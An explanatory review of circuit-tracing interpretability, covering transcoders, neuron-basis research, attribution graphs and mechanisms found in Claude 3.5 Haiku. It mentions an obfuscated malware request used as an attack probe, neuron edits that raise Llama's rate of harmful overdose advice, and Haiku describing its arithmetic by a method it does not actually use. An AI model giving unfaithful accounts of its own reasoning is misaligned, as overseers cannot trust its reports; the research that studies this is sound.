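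Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, but its error was almost twice as high, at 21.7%.

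A harder test is to run the 18-layer model with all its MLP layers replaced by the CLT. This replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the prompts. The researchers had kept only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest tokens. Errors also build up, because each layer receives a residual stream that earlier reconstructions have distorted, and the CLT wasn't trained on such inputs. A replacement that disagrees with the original on half of these prompts can't stand in for it in general, so the researchers correct its errors separately for each prompt they study.

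Combining layers can also misrepresent how the original model computes its output. In the per-layer version of the Copenhagen example, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other. The CLT does not show this interaction, so if the original model works that way, the CLT reaches the same output by a different mechanism.

CLTs also take a lot of compute to train. Each feature needs a separate output vector for every layer it writes to, so in a model with L layers, a CLT has about L/2 times as many decoder parameters as per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with two million features for the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours to train on one H100, a data-centre chip. One with five million features for the nine-billion-parameter version would take about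 3,844 hours. With the same training compute, though, CLTs did at least as well as per-layer transcoders, because they need fewer features to reach the same quality.

### Features that are too specific

Ameisen and colleagues searched Haiku's CLT for a general "say during" feature, using twelve prompts that the model completes with that word. No feature was active on all twelve. Each "say during" feature they found responded to only some of the prompts, and these features were less general in larger CLTs.

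Researchers call this feature splitting. A related problem is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. The general feature might then represent "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". The sparsity penalty encourages this because the penalty is lower when only the specific feature activates than when both do.

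Splitting matters for circuits because two prompts may involve the same mechanism but activate different features. Comparing their traces would then suggest two mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues manually group features that play the same role on a prompt into supernodes, which takes a lot of work and probably loses information. A smaller CLT would have broader features but capture less of the model's computation. Several groups have proposed "Matryoshka" SAEs, which nest small sets of general features inside larger sets of specific ones, but the trade-off between detail and generality remains unsettled.

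### The return to neurons

In 2025, neurons seemed clearly worse than learned features, which would make these drawbacks easier to accept. Ameisen and colleagues included a neuron baseline that set every activation below a threshold to zero, and they tried a range of thresholds. On every metric they reported, CLTs beat per-layer transcoders, and both beat the thresholded neurons by a wide margin.

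Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a fair comparison would replace CLT features with neurons and keep the rest of the tracing method the same. The earlier test instead used a threshold to select neurons by how active they are, but a very active neuron may have nothing to do with the answer.

In their own experiments, they compared neurons with SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should assign a higher probability to "like" than to "likes". They ranked the units by estimated effect on the difference between the two verbs' logits, kept the top ones and mean-ablated the rest. Two changes to earlier practice made neurons competitive with SAE features.

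One change was to use the MLP activations before the matrix W₂ as the "neuron" baseline. Previous comparisons had used the MLP layer's output, after W₂. The change made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A plausible reason is that the MLP's nonlinearity acts on each activation separately, which encourages individual activations to carry meaning, while nothing similar encourages individual coordinates of the output to do so.

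The other change was a better attribution method, called RelP. It treats each nonlinear operation as multiplication by a constant, fixed at its value on the current input, and then estimates every neuron's effect in one backward pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's performance, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. Circuits built from SAE features had to be about the same size.

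The test sentences were simple templates, and the neurons were compared with SAE features rather than CLT features. The links between neurons were also much less sparse than the neurons themselves. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 links to recover more than 80% of the performance.

They also traced the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 important neurons they picked 23 with informative descriptions, which fell into the same six groups that researchers had found with CLT features in a different model. Rescaling the activations of a group changed the model's top answer in the expected way, except for the group representing the general idea of a state. In most of a set of 50 such questions, rescaling a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

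A list of 257 neurons is still hard for a person to interpret, so neurons need grouping just as split features do. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this. It groups neurons that are driven by similar input tokens and promote similar output tokens, then has language models write and score a description of each group. On the capitals task, these descriptions predicted what activates a group about as well as human-written ones did (an average correlation of 0.77 against 0.78) and predicted the group's effect on the output better (0.81 against 0.65).

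In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* made a stronger case for neurons, arguing that most neurons in modern language models have one main job. A neuron in these models can have a strongly positive or strongly negative activation, and Cammarata counts these two poles separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. For comparison, the median neuron in Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata acknowledges that the new figures depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations are included. For instance, a neuron that responds to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

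Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, also rejects the evidence that first made superposition persuasive, including that paper's example of a car feature spread over dog neurons in InceptionV1. According to Cammarata, nothing in the network uses that combination of neurons. Changing the architecture while keeping the same size and training data made 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to neurons whose function expands step by step. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

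Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published more systematic measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* in November 2026. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers consists of many small networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every forward pass, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

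They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the neurons that drove it and the neurons that used its output. Most neurons had only one such pattern, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents wrote short descriptions of the neurons, and a judge model used them to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since random text seldom resembles what a neuron responds to. Simulating activations from the descriptions was harder. For strong activations, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

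Later that month, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported work from a fellowship programme at Anthropic in which they judged neurons by what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks polysemantic because it is active both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the Gospels, but in both cases it adds "John", for the tool John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

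In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether such neurons are useful in practice. Either an AI agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons. The selected neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### How far the results conflict

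Much of the apparent contradiction arises because the researchers measured different things. The 2025 comparison applied a single threshold to all neurons and judged them on general text. Arora and colleagues selected neurons by their effect on a particular answer, and Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest ones in each layer. Neurons could do poorly on the first test and still do well on the other two. The models also differed, and Arora and colleagues suggest that recent MLP designs, which multiply each neuron's activation by a learned gate, may have made activations sparser.

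The two kinds of unit also trade accuracy against simplicity differently. Haiku's CLT described a token with 235 features across all layers, but with a substantial error. Tigges and colleagues barely harmed their model, but they kept 320 neurons in every layer and left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculates that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons when the shared expert is included. inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons per token 23 open models (17 dense and six mixture-of-experts) each need to limit the increase in loss to the same 2.9%. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 286,000, or 21.5% of its neurons. So even when neurons have clear meanings, the computation they form can be far too large for a person to follow. A circuit for one narrow task avoids this problem only because it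 leaves out everything irrelevant to the task.

The disagreement over superposition is more direct, since Cammarata denies the explanation that motivated SAEs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes a middle position, in which models use superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that the stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would produce too much interference. If Linsefors is right, researchers could read neurons directly but might still need learned features to interpret the vectors that pass between layers.

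Tracing the same prompts in the same model with neurons and with CLT features, using the same attribution method and ablation, would show more about how the two compare than another count of interpretable neurons. Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed CLTs, has become less focused on decomposing models completely. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has shifted towards nearer-term safety work, such as monitoring models for misaligned reasoning that they don't put into words.

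### Training models to have readable units

Developers can train a model to have good units instead of searching for them in a finished model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. For each of a set of simple tasks, they then removed as many parts as they could without losing the model's ability to do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with a similar loss on training text. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

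At a given size, a model with sparser weights predicts text worse. Making models larger improves the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Llama 3.1 8B, by comparison, has eight billion. They therefore also tried to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", linear maps that convert between its internal vectors and those of the dense model, so that a mixture of layers from the two could still predict text.

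With so few connections, even single weights can be meaningful. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) includes a case study of a neuron whose activation is high on verbs of speech, such as "announced" and "whispered", and strongly negative on "is" and "are". The case study goes through the neuron's weights one at a time, which would be impractical for a neuron with thousands of them.

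Another approach limits activations instead of weights. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model that keeps only the strongest activations at each step. A language model described 100 randomly chosen neurons, then used the descriptions to predict which of 20 new passages would activate each neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time, a relative improvement of 43% over a dense model with the same loss. The dense model's score must have been about 61%, close to the 50% expected from guessing and far below the 95% that Tigges and colleagues reported for neurons in an ordinary model. Tigges and colleagues used a much larger model, more elaborate descriptions and a different selection of passages, so the gap gives some idea of how much such scores depend on the test.

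Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, show that some interpretability is practical at a larger scale. Their Steerling-8B has eight billion parameters and generates text by filling in masked tokens. Before computing the logits, it passes its final internal vector through a module that represents more than 33,000 labelled concepts, plus a remainder for whatever those concepts don't cover. The logits are an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and the remainder. On benchmarks, the model came within about 10% of the average of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and in smaller experiments the penalty from adding the module did not grow with scale. A user can see which concepts produced a token, but because the module comes after the transformer layers, the circuits that produced the concepts still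 have to be traced through ordinary neurons and attention heads.

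## Building an attribution graph for one prompt

An attribution graph shows which of the features active on a prompt affected which others, and which affected one prediction of the next token. A list of the active neurons or features doesn't show this. The graph's nodes include the prompt's tokens, the active features and the most likely next tokens. Each edge has a number giving the direct effect of one node on another.

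Ameisen and colleagues explain the method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer research model completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model has to work the acronym out. Building the graph takes eight steps:

1. Run the prompt through the original model and record its internal vectors and attention patterns.
2. Substitute transcoders for the MLP layers.
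3. Add whatever the transcoders missed, so that the outputs match the original's exactly.
4. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation.
5. Compute the direct effect of each node on every later one.
6. Prune the nodes and edges that matter little to the answer.
7. Group features that play the same role into supernodes.
8. Label the features and groups.

The core of the calculation comes from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), which builds a graph by extending paths one step at a time and keeping only the strongest few at each length. Ameisen and colleagues added cross-layer transcoders, a way to account for transcoder errors, and pruning based on the whole graph.

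### The local replacement model

Since the replacement model often predicts a different token from the original, step 3 corrects its errors for the prompt under study. If an MLP layer adds 1.0 to some entry of the residual stream and the transcoders supply only 0.8, an error term adds the missing 0.2. Adding these error terms and freezing the attention patterns and normalisation produces the local replacement model, called local because the error terms are correct only for this prompt. In the graph, the error terms appear as error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no inputs.

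The exact match doesn't show that the transcoders work well. If they produced only zeros, the error terms would supply the entire output of every MLP layer and the match would still be perfect. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere. The error terms also stay constant when a researcher changes something earlier in the network, though the computation they stand for might change. Researchers have to test by experiment how well the graph predicts the original model's response to such changes.

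Freezing makes the effects between features linear, so doubling a feature's activation doubles its direct effect on any later feature. Attention, normalisation and the MLP's nonlinearity normally prevent this. Suppose an attention head gives the token "Digital" a weight of 0.5. The vector at "Digital" helps determine that weight, so doubling the vector might also raise the weight to 0.7, and the head's output from that position would more than double. With the weight frozen at 0.5, the output exactly doubles. Normalisation divides a vector by a number that depends on the vector's own size, and freezing makes that number constant. The transcoders have already moved the MLP's nonlinearity inside individual features.

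Each feature still has a threshold, but the graph is linear in its pre-activation, which is the total input the feature receives before the threshold applies. This total is exactly the sum of the feature's incoming edges, so the graph fully divides each feature's activity among its causes.

### Computing the edges

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is the source's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them:

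edge(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

For a cross-layer transcoder, which writes to many layers, the strength is a sum over all the layers that s writes to before t reads:

w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓᵀ J_ℓ e_t, for ℓ from the layer of s to the layer just before t

Here d_s,ℓ is the vector that s writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the encoder vector of t, which determines what t responds to. J_ℓ is the frozen Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in the residual stream at the source's layer and position alters the stream where t reads it. It is computed with the attention patterns, normalisation and MLP outputs held constant. Holding the MLP outputs constant excludes routes through other features, so the edge measures only the direct effect. With per-layer transcoders, the sum has one term. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this version for a Gemma 3 model that takes images as well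 as text.

The Jacobian is a sum over paths. At each layer, information either stays in the residual stream at its current position, which leaves it unchanged, or goes through an attention head, which multiplies it by the head's attention weight and OV matrix. Suppose a "Digital" feature has activation 4 and the target is a feature at the final position that promotes answers starting with D. One head has an attention weight of 0.5 on "Digital", and its OV matrix transforms the "Digital" feature's vector into one whose dot product with the target's encoder is 0.8. That path contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A second head has a weight of 0.2 and a dot product of −0.5, so it contributes −0.1. The two paths add up to a connection strength of 0.3, so the edge is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. If the target's other incoming edges add up to 2.0, its pre-activation is 3.2.

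When both features are at the same token position, a direct path through the residual stream also connects them, and its strength is the virtual weight between them. This weight is the same for every prompt, but the strength of any path through attention depends on the prompt.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes the usual way to compute a graph's edges without enumerating the paths. The program inserts the target's encoder vector as a gradient at the point where the target reads, then runs one backward pass through the frozen model. It multiplies the gradient that arrives at each earlier node by what that node wrote, which gives all of the target's incoming edges at once. For a logit, the program inserts the token's unembedding vector minus the average over the vocabulary, so anything that raises every logit equally cancels out. A full graph needs one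 backward pass for each active feature and each logit.

### Influence, completeness and replacement

Edges show only direct effects, but most features affect the answer through other features. To measure a node's total influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. They put these shares into a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Multiplying A by itself gives the strength of all two-step paths, multiplying again gives all three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix adds them up:

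B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix, and the formula on the right is the matrix version of the rule for summing a geometric series. The series ends because edges only run forwards through the model.

In a very small graph, the calculation is easy to follow. A logit receives 75% of its input from a feature F and 25% from an error node. F receives 80% of its own input from a token and 20% from another error node. The token has no direct edge to the logit, but the two-step path has a strength of 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. The errors have one direct route and one through F:

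| Source | Direct | Through F | Total influence on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.75 | none | 0.75 |
| Token | none | 0.75 × 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Error into the logit | 0.25 | none | 0.25 |
| Error into F | none | 0.75 × 0.20 | 0.15 |

The token therefore accounts for 60% of the output and the errors for 40%. F's 75% isn't an additional share, because F only passes on what it receives from the token and its error node. If a graph contains several logits, researchers average the influence on each, weighted by the logit's probability.

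*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines two scores that use these quantities to measure how much of the computation the features explain. The replacement score is the fraction of influence on the logits that starts at the tokens rather than at an error, which is 0.60 here. The completeness score is the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, averaged over nodes with more weight on the more influential ones. In the small graph, the logit has a weight of 1 and a fraction of 0.75, while F has a weight of 0.75 and a fraction of 0.80. The average is (0.75 + 0.60) ÷ 1.75, or about 0.77. Completeness is higher because it partly counts paths that start at an error but pass through features near the output.

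The choice of score matters when comparing transcoders. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for per-layer transcoders. The replacement scores were much further apart, at 0.61 and 0.37. Path length probably explains much of the larger gap. On an analogy prompt about capital cities, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If errors account for 20% of the influence at each step, 64% remains after two steps and 41% after four.

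Influence uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether an effect is positive or negative. If one feature adds 6 to a logit and another subtracts 5, their shares of the influence are about 55% and 45%, although together they raise the logit by only 1. A researcher has to check the signed edges to see that the two features oppose each other.

### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues first rank the nodes by influence on the logits and keep the top ones that account for 80% of the total influence. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's own influence, and keep the top edges that make up 98% of the total score. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, and lowers completeness by about 20%. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* describes a simpler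 rule that deletes every edge below a fixed size. That rule could keep a large edge into a feature that has almost no effect on the answer.

The thresholds are arbitrary, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. They show the trade-off on a second acronym prompt, about an "International Advanced Security Group", treating everything they pruned as error when they calculate the score:

| Influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness |
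|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness only slightly, but pruning it from 55 to 27 lowers completeness by 0.12. A person can study 55 nodes individually, but that graph leaves almost a third of the weighted input unexplained. Many pruned graphs are much larger, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

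### From features to a readable circuit

A node is a feature at one token position, so a feature active on three tokens appears three times. To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at the texts that activate it most, the tokens it directly promotes, and its neighbours in the graph. Features in early layers often respond to particular words, and features in late layers often promote particular words, so both are fairly easy to label. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label.

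Several features often have the same role in a prompt. In the acronym prompt, three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Only the initial D matters here, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues combine them into one supernode. They generally want the members of a supernode to promote one another and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes.

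The edge between two supernodes is a weighted average of the share of input that each feature in the target group gets from the source group. Features that get more of their input from outside their own group count for more. Suppose the target group has two features. The first gets all its input from outside the group, including 50% from the source group. The second gets 80% of its input from the first feature and 20% from outside the group, including 10% from the source group. The edge is (1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1) ÷ 1.2, or about 0.43, whereas a plain average would be 0.30. The weighting keeps connections within a group from hiding what activates the group from outside.

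The simplified "DAG" graph has three main paths, one from each word that supplies a letter. Features for "Digital" activate "say D_" features at the end of the prompt, which promote answers with D in first position. Features for "Analytics" and "Group" do the same for A in second position and G in third. The letter features then activate others such as "say DA_" and "say DAG", which raise the logit of the answer. Attention heads carry the information from each word to the end of the prompt, and MLP layers there amplify it. Each word also has a direct edge to the logit that passes only through attention.

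The model also has to produce an acronym and continue from the N already there. The graph contains one feature for being in an acronym and another for following an N at the start of one. In the graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the logit. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by changing where the heads attend, which a graph with frozen attention patterns can't show.

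This account depends on a lot of human judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried grouping features automatically, by their outputs or by their position in the graph, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Their supernode for Michael Jordan on another prompt includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name. They also mislabelled some features. On addition problems, where they could check a feature on every possible input, they found that a feature they had taken to represent any sum ending in 5 actually represents "a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9". Such errors are probably harder to notice in ordinary text.

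Ameisen and colleagues also did not measure how much of the computation the supernodes in their simplified diagrams explain. They deliberately left out parts that are necessary but dull, such as features that recognise a maths problem. The completeness of the pruned graph is therefore weak evidence of how complete the simplified diagram is.

### Where the graph goes blank

Transcoders work poorly on some prompts. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing malware, written with scrambled letters and erratic capitals, and the model refused. The graph shows features related to refusal at the start of the assistant's turn, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes. Error nodes have no inputs, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal. Transcoders learn from ordinary text, so they are likely to do worst on unusual inputs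 like this one, which are among the inputs that people studying attacks on models most want to explain.

The graph includes only active features, but a model's answer can also depend on a feature being off. For example, Haiku has features that promote saying it can't answer a question, and features for familiar people suppress them. When Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, the suppressed features don't appear in the graph, so the graph omits part of the reason Haiku answered.

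A researcher who suspects an inactive feature matters can add it to the graph. Finding candidates among tens of millions of features is harder. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looked at features active in at least one prompt of each pair. This works if the researcher already knows which contrast to draw, but it gives up one of the method's main advantages, the ability to explore a graph without a hypothesis. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest looking for features that become active when a single other feature is ablated.

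### The circuit-tracer library

At first, there was no public code for running the method. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that covers every step after training the transcoders: computing the graph, pruning it, annotating it and changing features to see what happens. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the project, according to the company's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models, hosts a version that requires no programming.

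The user supplies a model, a set of transcoders and one prompt, whereas earlier tools for finding feature circuits required a dataset of prompts and a metric. By default, the library traces back from the most likely next tokens, up to ten, until they cover 95% of the probability. It can also trace the difference between two logits.

Hanna and Ameisen report that the calculation took a few seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one. Memory is a bigger constraint than time, because a model's transcoders are often much larger than the model. The library keeps their decoders on disk until it needs them, so a free online GPU with 15 gigabytes of memory is enough for the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Larger models need up to 40 gigabytes. The upper limit in 2025 was 14 billion parameters, but the documentation of a fork, *circuit-tracer*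 on PyPI, lists transcoders for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion.

Long prompts are still difficult to trace because the number of active features grows in proportion to the prompt's length, and the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of features. Hanna and Ameisen therefore traced back from at most 7,500 features, choosing the most influential ones as the calculation proceeded. A transcoder with 235 active features per token, like the largest one for Haiku, would reach that limit after about 32 tokens.

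To check the library, Hanna and colleagues traced the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas in Gemma 2, and again found Texas features between Dallas and Austin. But labelling features and creating supernodes was still largely manual. The software has since gained new kinds of node, and in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced graphs with interpretable attention units for a small Qwen model.

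### Automating the groups and labels

A graph that takes a minute to compute can take a person far longer to interpret, so several projects have tried to automate the interpretation. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to cluster features into labelled supernodes that Neuronpedia can display. ADAG, the neuron-based method by Arora and colleagues, automates the whole process, from tracing to written descriptions.

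ADAG gives each neuron an attribution profile for every prompt. The profile records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each of the most likely output tokens. Human labellers usually look at the text around where a feature is active and at the tokens it promotes directly, but this can miss distant effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation only in the first three layers.

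Two neurons belong together if both halves of their profiles are similar. ADAG measures the similarity of each half, sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean, 2xy ÷ (x + y), which is low if either value is low. Two neurons that respond to the same tokens (similarity 0.9) but have mostly different effects (0.1) score 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. ADAG averages these scores over the prompts and divides the neurons into groups, but a person has to choose the number of groups. When Arora and colleagues chose 16 for the state-capitals task, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had opposite effects on every output token considered. Applying a standard clustering algorithm directly to the profiles gave 14.4%.

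Language models then write the descriptions. The comparison with human-written descriptions somewhat favoured the models, because they wrote 20 descriptions for each group and only the best one counted.

Arora and colleagues also ran the pipeline on the capitals task, this time with 64 groups, and tested the groups by setting their neurons' activations to zero. With no groups zeroed, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without the group labelled "Dallas Texas", this fell to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Without a group that promotes the names of capital cities, the model answered "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. Both results fit the labels. Most of the other groups had little effect when zeroed alone.

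A harder test used a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B to give harmful medical advice. In the prompt, a hurried user complains about "ridiculous" advice and has five pills left over, and the model may recommend taking all five at once. Arora and colleagues traced 150 variants of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. On the original prompt, 28% of the model's answers were harmful. Switching off 13 neurons that respond to the word "pills" raised the rate to 88%, so these neurons seem to help the model recognise the danger. Doubling the activations of 23 neurons that respond to "ridiculous" raised the rate to 90%. Both changes also made more of the answers incoherent.

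Switching off another group, of 51 neurons, eliminated the harmful answers. This group acts mainly at the last token before the answer, and Arora and colleagues think it is responsible for following instructions in general, even though ADAG's label for it, "urgent medication reminders", makes it sound like a specific cause of the bad advice.

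## Mechanisms found in language models

The best-known results of circuit tracing come from one commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the 30-million-feature CLT to trace the model on tasks ranging from arithmetic to medical questions. For each case, they labelled and grouped the features, then tested the graph on the original model. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes.

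### Adding 36 and 59

Feature labels are most reliable for addition, because Anthropic's researchers ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded which sums activated each feature at the equals sign. They traced the prompt "calc: 36+59=".

The graph shows Haiku adding 36 and 59 along three paths. One path works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, written "_6 + _9", which activates features for a sum ending in 5. Another path estimates the size of the answer. Features for the approximate size of each number activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates a feature for a sum near 92. A third path, of intermediate precision, narrows the estimate further. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. If someone asks Haiku how it got 95, its answer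 describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which is not the method in the graph.

The researchers call features such as "_6 + _9" lookup features, because they work like entries in a memorised addition table. The model needs this intermediate step for a mathematical reason. The total input to a feature is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. If f(a, b) is the total input on the problem a + b, then

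f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

since both sides add up the same four contributions. Now suppose a feature detected every sum of 5 directly from the two numbers. Both terms on the left would be above its threshold, so at least one term on the right would be too. The feature would then also activate for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, and neither of those is 5. Lookup features avoid the problem by recognising particular combinations first, and later features can then collect all the combinations with the same result.

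To test the graph, the researchers set one group of features at a time to the negative of its normal value. Doing this to the "_6" features suppressed the whole last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became the one that 9 + 9 would give. The same test on the "_9" features produced 91, whereas 6 + 6 would end in 2, so the first result is weak evidence that the model added 9 to itself. A safer conclusion is that the last digit and the approximate size depend on separate features. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of the two numbers supported this, since it weakened the size path but not the last-digit path.

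The "_6 + _9" feature is also active in text that contains no explicit sum, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume dates from 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature helps the model predict that year. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with "_9 + _9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence for the label, because the researchers had worked it out from arithmetic prompts and it correctly predicted the effect in a citation.

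Lookup features may not fully describe how the model adds. In August 2025, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduced a joint review of circuit research by five organisations, which cites separate evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of addition don't show a helix. Transcoder training rewards preserving information but not geometry, so a transcoder could split one continuous structure into many separate lookup features. The graph would then correctly show which properties of 36 and 59 matter, but miss the general rule the model applies to them.

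### Recall in two steps

The introductory example in the Haiku study was the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model could answer it by first working out that the state is Texas, or by recalling a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contains both routes. Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin", and direct positive edges also run from Dallas to Austin. Other groups later traced the same question with neurons and in smaller models.

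When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it gave answers that weren't capitals. In the most specific test, they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt that asked about Oakland instead of Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento". Some replacements that weren't US states also worked, but they needed stronger activations. These swaps show that the intermediate step can determine the answer, but not how much of the normal answer comes from that step and how much from the shortcut.

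The intermediate step can also be something that isn't mentioned in the prompt. In one medical case, a woman 30 weeks pregnant has high blood pressure, a headache and abnormal liver results, and Haiku suggests asking about visual disturbances. The graph shows features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Suppressing them made the model suggest asking about decreased appetite instead, which is a symptom of gallbladder disease. Features for that alternative diagnosis had also been active in the graph.

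Another medical graph was less clear. Haiku suggested asking a breathless man with swollen ankles about chest pain, which is a good way to tell two likely heart conditions apart. Lindsey and colleagues found features for both conditions but couldn't tell whether the model was comparing the two conditions.

### Features shared between languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese to find out whether it uses the same mechanism in different languages. In each graph, features for smallness and for antonyms lead to features for largeness, while separate features track the language and help select the right word. Of the 27 features in the groups that looked multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only ten survived pruning in all three graphs. A feature can therefore be active in all three languages without having much influence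 in each of them.

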